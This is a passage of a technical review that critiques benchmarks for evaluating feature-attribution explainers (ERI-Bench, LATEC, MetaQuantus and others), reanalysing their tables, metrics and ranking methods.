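| Random scores | 7.066 / 7.091 / 0.004 / 0.602 | 32.556 / 31.790 / 0.002 / 0.431 | 6.356 / 5.649 / 0.006 / 0.444 |
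| MCIR | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MI and HSIC | 1 / 1 / 1 / – | 1 / 1 / 1 / – | 1 / 1 / 1 / – |

These numbers make little sense as drifts. They would mean that random scores are steadier over time than Integrated Gradients on EEG (0.004 against 0.024), although random scores change enormously under noise. One drift is negative, which is impossible for a distance, and the formula would give it an ERI of 1.41.

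Judging by the appendices, most entries seem to be scores, so higher is better. Sengupta and colleagues identify Integrated Gradients' 0.997 on EEG there as its ERI-S and its 0.323 on HAR as its ERI-M. They also describe ERI-M as the cosine similarity between average explanations at successive checkpoints, which can be negative. SHAP's −0.289 on HAR would then mean its average explanations pointed in partly opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next.

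Random's large values also fit this reading. Some formulas in the appendices use 1 − distance instead of 1/(1 + drift), and the researchers say they made Random's negative scores positive for display. UCI HAR has 561 features, and two independent lists of 561 standard normal numbers are about 33.5 apart. That gives a score of 1 − 33.5 = −32.5, which is close to the printed 32.556 once the minus sign is removed.

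The time column is harder to interpret. In the main text, Sengupta and colleagues treat the 0.0236 for Integrated Gradients on EEG as a drift and convert it into an ERI-T of 0.977, a sign of smooth explanations. In an appendix, they average the same column as scores and conclude that ERI-T is low for EEG and HAR, which they call non-temporal. Random's near-zero entries on all three datasets support reading the column as scores, because unrelated explanations have a similarity of about zero. Integrated Gradients would then be hardly steadier than random scores between consecutive EEG inputs.

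Two rows contain no measurements. According to a footnote, MCIR's drift is zero "by construction", and the entries for MI and HSIC are normalised dependence scores included for reference. The last four rows therefore mix scores, absolute values of scores, assumed drifts and a different quantity.

If the entries for the established explainers are scores, they suggest that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and permutation importance barely react to small noise on any of the three datasets, while SHAP reacts more, especially on HAR. The explainers differ more in the model-update column, but that column deserves little trust because random scores beat Integrated Gradients there on HAR (0.431 against 0.323).

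These results are milder than the "widespread reliability failures" described in the abstract. In the discussion, the researchers call redundancy a dominant failure mode, yet every established explainer scores above 0.91 for redundancy, except SHAP on HAR. In an appendix, they describe modern explainers as generally robust to small perturbations and mild redundancy.

### Is steadiness necessary?

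A separate control experiment, which uses drifts and the ERI formula consistently, compares gradient × input with three explainers that carry little or no information about individual inputs. To measure usefulness, Sengupta and colleagues fitted a linear model to each explainer's highest-ranked features and calculated R², the share of variation that the model accounts for.

| Explainer | Time drift | ERI-T | R² with the top features |
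|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.874 | 0.205 | 0.869 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.728 |
| Average attribution for every input | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.228 |
| Constant | 0.000 | 1.000 | −0.0002 |

The constant explainer gets a perfect ERI-T score but is useless, as expected from the general argument about null explainers. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and suggest requiring usefulness alongside a good ERI score.

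Steadiness over time is clearly not sufficient to make an explainer useful. The table suggests it isn't necessary either, because the least steady explainer has the highest R², and a lower ERI-T goes with a higher R² throughout.

One could defend "necessary" by noting that gradient × input was fairly steady in other respects, with drifts of 0.136 under noise and 0.178 under redundancy (scores of 0.88 and 0.85). The usefulness test is also narrow. An explainer could do well on it by choosing good features overall, even if its hour-by-hour scores vary too much for an operator to follow. The explainer that uses only the label reaches an R² of 0.728, so a high R² doesn't require good explanations of individual predictions. The experiment therefore refutes the claim for feature selection but leaves it open for other uses.

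One of the paper's own theorems also limits the claim. It shows that an explainer can't be steady where the model's output jumps if it is minimally faithful, meaning that a large change in the output must produce a noticeable change in the explanation. Sengupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the model or measuring steadiness away from such jumps, so they require steady explanations only where the model is steady.

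*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) builds a metric on the idea that predictions and explanations should be sensitive to the same input features. A constant explainer should fail this test whenever the prediction responds to its inputs.

Some evidence suggests that steadiness and usefulness go together among established methods. In a small simulated system, two features cause the outcome and a third is noise. Seven methods rank in the same order by ERI-S, from Integrated Gradients (0.99) to random scores (0.75), as they do by the importance they assign to the causes (0.87 down to 0.04). However, it is unclear how this importance is measured. It can't be a simple share, because random scores should put about two-thirds of their weight on two features out of three, far more than 0.04.

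The Norwegian data show the opposite pattern. If the main table contains scores, permutation importance is steadier than SHAP in all four tests. However, its top features give an R² of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for SHAP. Sengupta and colleagues describe permutation importance, MI and HSIC as "low-ERI" methods in this comparison, although elsewhere they report near-perfect reliability for MI and HSIC.

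They also propose ERI-M for choosing between checkpoints with similar prediction errors. Over ten training runs of a load-forecasting network, the checkpoint chosen with ERI-M had the lowest error in six (seven according to the text), and in the others its error was at most 1–2% higher. Breaking ties this way therefore adds little error, but it only finds a checkpoint whose average explanation resembles its neighbour's. ERI-M also covers models retrained with different seeds, where a difference in explanations can be informative. Rawal and colleagues value explanations partly as a way to distinguish between models that perform equally well.

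### When one feature copies another

The redundancy test is based on the reasonable expectation that adding a Fahrenheit column to a table that already has the temperature in Celsius shouldn't change which factor seems important. But it's hard to decide how the two columns should share the credit.

In an appendix, Sengupta and colleagues consider an explainer that weights two redundant features by 10 and 0. They write that it "arbitrarily favors" one of them and should get a low ERI-R, while equal weights would score near 1. But if the model is f = 10x₁ + 0x₂, the weights 10 and 0 describe it exactly. When both features equal 2, the output is 20 and the faithful attribution is (20, 0). Changing x₂ alone doesn't change the output, so an equal split of (10, 10) would be wrong for this model. That split would be right for f = 5x₁ + 5x₂, which gives the same output whenever x₁ = x₂.

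The paper doesn't use the symmetric rule consistently. In its proof that MI and HSIC fail the redundancy axiom, they fail because they give two identical features the same positive score, when the copy's extra score should vanish. The main text uses a third definition, which drops the copy's score, merges the features and compares what remains with the explanation of the merged input. If the merged model is 10x, the explanation of the merged input is 20.

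| Attribution at (2, 2) | Model it describes | Do the copies get equal scores? | Does x₂ get zero? | Drift under the main definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 10x₁ | No | Yes | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 5x₁ + 5x₂ | Yes | No | 10 |
| (0, 0) | Neither | Yes | Yes | 20 |

The faithful attribution (20, 0) breaks the rule of equal scores but gets a perfect ERI-R of 1 under the main definition, while the equal split follows the rule and gets only 0.09. This ranking depends on how the features are merged. The paper's merging step also adds the copy's value to the remaining feature, so 2 becomes 4. If the original models receive that 4 with x₂ set to zero, the drifts for the first two rows become 20 and 10, and the equal split scores higher.

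Under a convergence theorem, ERI-R approaches 1 as the copy becomes perfect. The theorem assumes, in a footnote, that the distance between the explanation and its merged version approaches zero. That distance is the drift, so the theorem assumes its own conclusion and can't show that any particular explainer behaves well.

The proof that SHAP fails uses the product x₁x₂. At (2, 2), with independent background values that average 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the SHAP scores are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. But columns with different averages aren't copies of each other in the background data, and if the averages are equal, the two scores are too.

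MCIR, the researchers' own method, illustrates what happens when both copies lose their credit. It scores a feature by the information it adds about the output Y beyond its most correlated neighbours:

MCIRᵢ = I(Y; Xᵢ | neighbours) / [ I(Y; Xᵢ | neighbours) + I(Y; neighbours and Xᵢ) ],

where I is mutual information. If temperature in Celsius is the only informative column, both terms in the denominator are equal and the score is 1/2. (That is also the maximum, although the paper gives it as 1, because a feature can't add more information than the whole group contains.) With Fahrenheit in the table as well, neither column adds anything to the other, and both score 0. The most important factor disappears from the explanation because someone duplicated it.

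Under the main definition, MCIR's drift for exact copies is then 1/2, not the zero in the table. The other zeros are also doubtful, because Sengupta and colleagues describe MCIR as dependent on both the input and the model. A drift of exactly zero over time means that every hour gets the same explanation, and a drift of zero across checkpoints means that updates to the model don't change the explanation.

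There is still a good case for grouping duplicates. Electricity forecasts use temperature, heating degree days (which are calculated from temperature) and recent load, which are all closely related. A model could rely on any of these, and retraining could shift it from one to another. An operator who asks whether cold weather is driving the forecast doesn't care which temperature column the network used. The models 10x₁ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ both give the pair a total of 20, so the total is stable across the two models and faithful to each.

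A redundancy test could therefore compare group totals, or treat the columns as one feature and remove them together. MCIR's (0, 0) would fail, while (20, 0) and (10, 10) would each pass for the model it describes. Individual scores are still needed for other questions, such as how the output changes when one sensor fails. If the sensor behind x₁ fails and reads zero, the first model's output falls from 20 to 0 and the second's falls from 20 to 10.

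The benchmark's test with a duplicated motion sensor shows why such a check also needs controls. Integrated Gradients gave the original sensor 0.42 and the copy 0.40, and received a redundancy score of 0.93. HSIC gave them values further apart, 0.58 and 0.52, but received a redundancy score of 1.00, as did random scores.

### Steady and abrupt explanations over time

Electricity demand usually changes gradually from hour to hour, so it is sensible to require steady explanations of demand forecasts. If a forecast and its inputs hardly change but the explanation switches from temperature to the day of the week and back, an operator can't use it to follow what is happening.

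Requiring explanations to stay stable over time is a bad requirement when the situation changes suddenly. For example, when a person who has been walking sits down, the network starts using different sensor signals. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt changes are expected at such transitions, and they praise Integrated Gradients for switching sharply at the boundaries between EEG microstates. However, ERI-T counts every change as drift, including those at transitions.

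It also can't distinguish a sharp change from a gradual one. Suppose a series has 11 steps, and the model switches from x₁ to x₂ halfway through. The table gives ERI-T computed with Euclidean distance.

| Explainer | What its scores do | Average drift | ERI-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at the switch | 0.141 | 0.876 |
| Blurred | Move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten equal steps | 0.141 | 0.876 |
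| Blind to the switch | Stay at (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The correct explainer makes one move of length 1.41 and the blurred one makes ten moves of length 0.141, so their explanations move the same total distance. ERI-T measures that distance, and an explainer can improve its score here only by missing part of the change.

When the boundaries are known, as in labelled activity recordings, a benchmark could measure drift within each activity and separately check that the explanation changes when the activity changes. When they are unknown, it could compare changes in the explanation with changes in the model's response to each feature. Without such a comparison, the drift of 3.87 for gradient × input is hard to judge, because its scores may have changed as a result of changes in the inputs.

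### How far the benchmark covers three data types

Images play only a small part in ERI-Bench. Sengupta and colleagues leave CIFAR-10 out of the main table because image explanations cover many pixels, so their drift isn't directly comparable with drift in the other data types. The detailed image results cover only Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.992 for noise, 0.812 for redundancy and 0.987 for model updates. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted edges, and the deletion curve did not fall steadily as its top pixels were removed. The researchers take this as an example of an explanation that is reliable but not necessarily faithful. A brief comparison of four explainers on images gives noise scores of 0.94 for Integrated Gradients and 0.87 for Grad-CAM++, with no explanation of why the first figure differs from the earlier 0.992.

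Only the Norwegian data provide a sequence model with a series of consecutive hours. The networks for EEG and HAR take a list of sensor features, which serve as the tabular data. These features do not represent loan applications or patient records well, since they are all numerical and come from a few instruments. The noise test, for instance, adds a small random number to every feature, which is realistic for an accelerometer but not for a column with only two possible values.

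## Whether scores and rankings carry over to other metrics, models and data

Like many benchmarks that recommend a method, ERI-Bench measures each explainer in several ways and averages the results into one number. Which explainer ranks first can depend on the averaging method and on the metrics, models and data used. A developer who picks the top explainer from a published table therefore needs to know how well the ranking carries over to her own model.

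### From scores to a ranking

Suppose three explainers have scores from 0 to 1 on a removal test, a localisation test and a stability test, where higher is better.

| Explainer | Removal | Localisation | Stability | Average | Average after rescaling | Average without stability | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | **0.70** | 2 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.57** | 0.44 | 0.55 | 2 |
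| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | **0.54** | 0.60 | 2 |

Explainer B has the highest plain average. But metrics with widely spread scores dominate a plain average. Many benchmarks therefore first rescale each metric so that the worst explainer scores 0 and the best scores 1. This rescaling puts C first. Dropping the stability test puts A first, and so does halving the stability scores, which a change of units could do.

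Ranks don't depend on units, and here they produce a three-way tie. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) uses ranks because every metric has its own scale and definition. However, a lead of 0.001 then counts as much as a lead of 0.2, and the result depends on which other explainers are included. If we add a fourth explainer with scores of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, A moves ahead with an average rank of 2, against 2.33 for B and C, although the scores of all three are unchanged.

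A benchmark that includes three versions of the same removal test gives that test three times the weight, so *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) looks for metrics that duplicate each other.

### Seventeen explainers and twenty metrics

LATEC, the benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compares 17 explainers on images, 3D volumes such as organ scans, and point clouds, which represent a surface as scattered points. Each data type has three datasets and three network designs, two convolutional and one transformer. Of the 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity, which is lower when a few features receive most of the importance. This makes 7,560 combinations with 50 scores each, which LATEC turns into a ranking in four steps.

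1. Take each explainer's median score for every metric, dataset and network.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks of one data type.
3. Rank the explainers on each metric separately.
4. Report each explainer's average rank, median rank and the standard deviation of its ranks, which shows how much the metrics disagree about it.

An explainer's rank can differ extremely from one metric to another. On images, one explainer built for transformers ranks first on three faithfulness metrics and last on a fourth. LRP ranks first on one metric and 11th or lower on the other ten. Occlusion ranks third on a test that removes whole regions but 16th on one that removes pixels one at a time, probably because occlusion works by covering regions.

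To measure overall agreement, the researchers tested whether the metrics' ranks for an explainer varied less than random ranks would, using a threshold that about 10% of random sets should pass. On images, a large majority of the tests passed for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (another name for GradientSHAP). Only about 27% passed for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The pass rate for the faithfulness and stability metrics alone was probably lower, around 14%, because the complexity metrics almost always agreed and make up 15% of the average.

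Ranks can also hide a metric's failure. On volumes, three faithfulness metrics rank all 17 explainers identically, mostly in the order the table lists them. The most likely cause is that software ranked tied or missing scores by position. Dropping these three metrics and averaging the other eight moves DeepLIFT from fifth to first for faithfulness and the transformer explainer from second to ninth.

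According to *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks of the same data type, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. The published average ranks support this for images, where the faithfulness rankings for convolutional networks and transformers have a correlation of 0.72. Rankings carry over much less well between data types. For convolutional networks, the correlation is 0.16 between images and volumes (which the three doubtful metrics may partly explain) and −0.33 between images and point clouds.

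Expected Gradients comes first for faithfulness on images, but on point clouds its average faithfulness rank is 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the midpoint. This weakens the benchmark paper's advice to start with the method, which the paper describes as consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability.

VarGrad's earlier success did not carry over either. It was clearly among the best methods when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks after removing pixels, but LATEC found no substantial gain in faithfulness from adding VarGrad or SmoothGrad to other explainers.

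### The same explainers on three networks

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 explainers on a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, whose image encoder is also a transformer but was trained to match images with captions. They used ImageNet and ten medical image datasets, and averaged ranks over six metrics. The table gives average ranks over the 11 datasets, calculated from the published figures for each kind of image, with places in brackets.

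| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.6 (1st) | 6.9 (10th) | 6.0 (6th) |
| Gradient | 4.9 (2nd) | 5.8 (4th) | 5.5 (4th) |
| Occlusion | 5.2 (3rd) | 5.3 (3rd) | 4.4 (1st) |
| Grad-CAM | 5.4 (4th) | 3.5 (1st) | 4.8 (2nd) |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.8 (8th) | 6.6 (8th) | 5.4 (3rd) |
| Random Direction Integrated Gradients | 7.0 (11th) | 7.4 (11th) | 7.3 (11th) |

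Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the choice of explainer should take the network into account, and a different explainer does rank first on each network. The full rankings are still positively correlated, at 0.44 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, 0.59 between ResNet-50 and CLIP, and 0.61 between the two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. With only 11 explainers, none of these correlations is significant at the usual 5% level, though 0.61 comes close.

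Much of the change comes from SmoothGrad. When it is excluded, the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base rises from 0.44 to 0.80. LATEC left SmoothGrad out of its main comparison, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The top methods on ResNet-50 also score closely enough that their ranking depends on how the results are averaged. The datasets cover ImageNet and five kinds of medical image, with one to three datasets for each. If each of these six groups counts equally, instead of each dataset, the plain gradient drops from second to fourth.

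One of the scores behind these ranks looks wrong. Occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50, which means its heatmaps never changed when the researchers added noise to the images. They attribute this to its deterministic sliding window, but Occlusion had a sensitivity of 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window.

The study has less evidence for its recommendations about particular kinds of image than for those about networks. For example, its advice for ultrasound comes from one dataset with 156 test images, of which the researchers used only those the network classified correctly. They also used only one trained network for each combination of design and dataset, so we can't tell whether two retrained ResNets would have differed as much as a ResNet and a transformer.

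### Similar names for different properties

Metrics can disagree because they measure different things under similar names. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in the 362 publications they reviewed and merged them into 41 groups. They classify 18 groups as measuring faithfulness, which they call fidelity, and three more as partly measuring it. Some of these metrics only require observing the model's outputs, while others require altering the input, retraining the model or using specially built data.

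The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a reference answer, either planted or marked by humans, although Dembinsky and colleagues note that human marks tend to reflect plausibility. Terms for stability vary too. Dembinsky and colleagues use "continuity" when similar inputs get similar explanations and "consistency" when repeated runs give the same explanation, while other reviews use "robustness" or "stability".

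Psychologists check whether tests with the same name belong together by looking at correlations. A test's results should correlate with those of tests for similar properties, and only with those, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains in a discussion of language-model benchmarks. LATEC's faithfulness metrics fail the first condition, since ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours, correlates negatively with metrics that delete pixels one by one. The results from Kowsar and colleagues fit the second condition better, since explainers that did well on a faithfulness metric often did badly on stability. This is a reason to report faithfulness and stability separately, because an average would hide which one an explainer lacks.

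### Testing the metrics with MetaQuantus

When two faithfulness metrics disagree, at least one may be faulty. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which tests metrics when no correct answer is known. It assumes that a good metric's scores stay stable under minor disturbances and change under disruptive ones.

1. Disturb the input or the network slightly, so that the predicted class stays the same. For example, add noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, or multiply each weight by a random number very close to 1.
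2. Compute the explanations and their metric scores again. The scores, and the order of the explainers, should stay about the same.
3. Repeat this with a disturbance strong enough to change the predicted class. The scores should now change, and they should get worse.
4. Average the results of the four checks.

The checks on whether scores changed use the p-value of a statistical test, which is high when two sets of scores look alike. The result is the p-value itself after a minor disturbance and 1 minus the p-value after a disruptive one. The other two results are the share of explainers' ranks that stayed the same and the share of scores that got worse.

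The next table shows results for six of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet, averaged over disturbed inputs and disturbed networks. The last two rows are controls, calculated with three explainers as in the experiment.

| Metric | Minor: same scores | Minor: same ranks | Disruptive: changed scores | Disruptive: worse scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
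| Weight randomisation | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Always the same score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the summed scores of removed pixels with the drop in the model's output. Its result was close to that of a metric that returns random numbers on every check. Pixel flipping, a removal test on single pixels, did much better.

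Disruptive changes hardly affected scores on the pointing game. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the marked object fills much of the image, even a poor heatmap is likely to hit it.

A good but slightly noisy metric would score at most about 0.88 overall, so a total of 1 is not a realistic target. Such a metric would get roughly 0.5 on the first check, because the p-value averages about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by random noise.

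The assumption about disruptive changes is harder to defend for faithfulness. Gradient × input can describe a linear model exactly both before and after its weights are scrambled. A perfect faithfulness metric would give it the top score both times, and so fail both disruptive checks. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable metric need not be valid. MetaQuantus can detect a metric that behaves like noise, but it can't confirm that a metric measures the right property.

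### Testing faithfulness metrics against known answers

Testing against a known correct explanation would check validity more directly. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, did this with decision trees, as they had when testing stability metrics. They trained one tree on images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on the same shapes on textured backgrounds. Each collection had 50,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The pixels that a tree checked served as the exact explanation of its prediction.

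In one study, researchers expected perfect scores from four faithfulness metrics, but none came close, and even the best was 30% away from the expected value. The researchers concluded that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

However, the explanations may not have been perfect by these metrics' definitions. Suppose a tree checks whether pixel 1 is brighter than 0.5, and then whether pixel 2 is. For an image with values of 0.9 and 0, both pixels are on the tree's path, so both get a score. But pixel 2 is already black, so replacing it with black can't change the output, and its correct score under a removal metric is 0. This could happen often in images with black backgrounds. The 30% therefore reflects both any faults in the metrics and a difference in what counts as a correct score.

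### From synthetic data to real data

Developers working with real scans want to know whether the explainer that ranked first on planted shapes will also rank first on their data. A direct test would run the same explainers and the same kind of network on both, rank the explainers on the planted shapes by how well they match the known answer, and correlate that ranking with the one on real data. None of the benchmark results described so far comes from such a test, and the related evidence is mixed.

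Turbé and colleagues found that Shapley value sampling ranked first on their synthetic series and in five of six comparisons on real ones. Both rankings came from a removal test, so they show that a removal ranking can carry over from synthetic to real data, but not that a ranking by overlap with the planted bursts would. The removal ranking may have carried over because the test gives the same explainer an advantage on any data. Baer and colleagues found on their synthetic series that success on a removal test was a poor guide to overlap.

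Rankings carry over less well for images. Grad-CAM did well on mosaics but badly on rendered scenes, while LRP did best on the rendered scenes but is near the bottom on most of LATEC's faithfulness metrics for images. Settings could explain part of this. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that LRP can beat all other explainers at localisation, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. Arras and colleagues reported the best of several variants.

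Rankings can change between models even when the data stay the same. In XAI-Units, for example, the fault in DeepLIFT's code had a large effect only on the hand-built network.

More experiments would not fully settle whether scores on synthetic data carry over to real data, because the correct explanations for real data are unknown. A low correlation between the two sets of scores could mean that the synthetic benchmark is unrealistic or that the removal test on the real data is faulty. Each kind of data lets the designer control different things.

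| Data and model | What the designer controls | What remains unknown or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, hand-built model | The data and the model's response to every feature | How trained models combine features |
| Synthetic data, trained model | Which features determine the label, how they correlate and how noisy they are | Which features the model learned to use; the variety of real data |
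| Real data with planted evidence, trained model | The position and meaning of the planted part | How the model uses the real surroundings |
| Real data, trained model | Only the changes made during a test | The correct answer |

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) separates functional tests from portability tests. Functional tests each check one requirement and usually need only small synthetic tables, while portability tests use real models. Two explainers can fail on the same real model for different reasons, and the result won't show what to repair. A functional test narrows down the fault but gives little indication of how often it matters in practice. It may be most informative to keep the explainers and network type fixed while moving from synthetic data to real data with planted evidence, where the correct answer is still known.

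### Controls and statistics for a credible ranking

Every ranking needs null explainers for comparison, as Dembinsky and colleagues recommend. Kowsar and colleagues use Random Direction Integrated Gradients as the lower bound. On ResNet-50, its average rank is 7.0, compared with 4.6 for the top method. The gap between first and second place is 0.3, an eighth of that difference. A constant explainer and an edge filter would test for other weaknesses.

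A fair comparison also needs settings that give each explainer a chance to work well. Belaid and colleagues used default settings and ran each test once without a fixed random seed, because many data scientists do the same. This is reasonable for measuring what a typical user gets, but an explainer that relies on random samples can pass or fail by luck. LATEC's researchers chose settings for each dataset by looking at the heatmaps, which may favour settings that produce plausible-looking results. To measure what the methods can do, it would be fairer to give every explainer the same amount of tuning, choose settings on separate data, and publish results for the defaults as well.

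The models should include several networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds. Testing on thousands of images gives a precise score for one network, but doesn't show how the score would differ for another. On the cartoon birds of Hesse and colleagues, retraining could change an explanation method's average score by more than many of the gaps between neighbouring ranks. LATEC did not retrain its networks with different seeds.

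Suppose we score two explainers on the same five retrained networks.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.72 |
| Explainer B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| A minus B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

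Explainer A is slightly better than B for this network design and dataset, based on the differences between their scores within each network. Their separate intervals overlap heavily because some networks are harder to explain than others, which affects both scores. Taking the differences within each network removes this shared variation. Testing A and B on different networks would have hidden this difference.

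Researchers can randomly draw networks, datasets and inputs from a benchmark's results, with replacement, and recompute the full ranking of explainers. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often each explainer comes first. An ordinary table would not show whether the winner led in 990 of those rankings or only 400.
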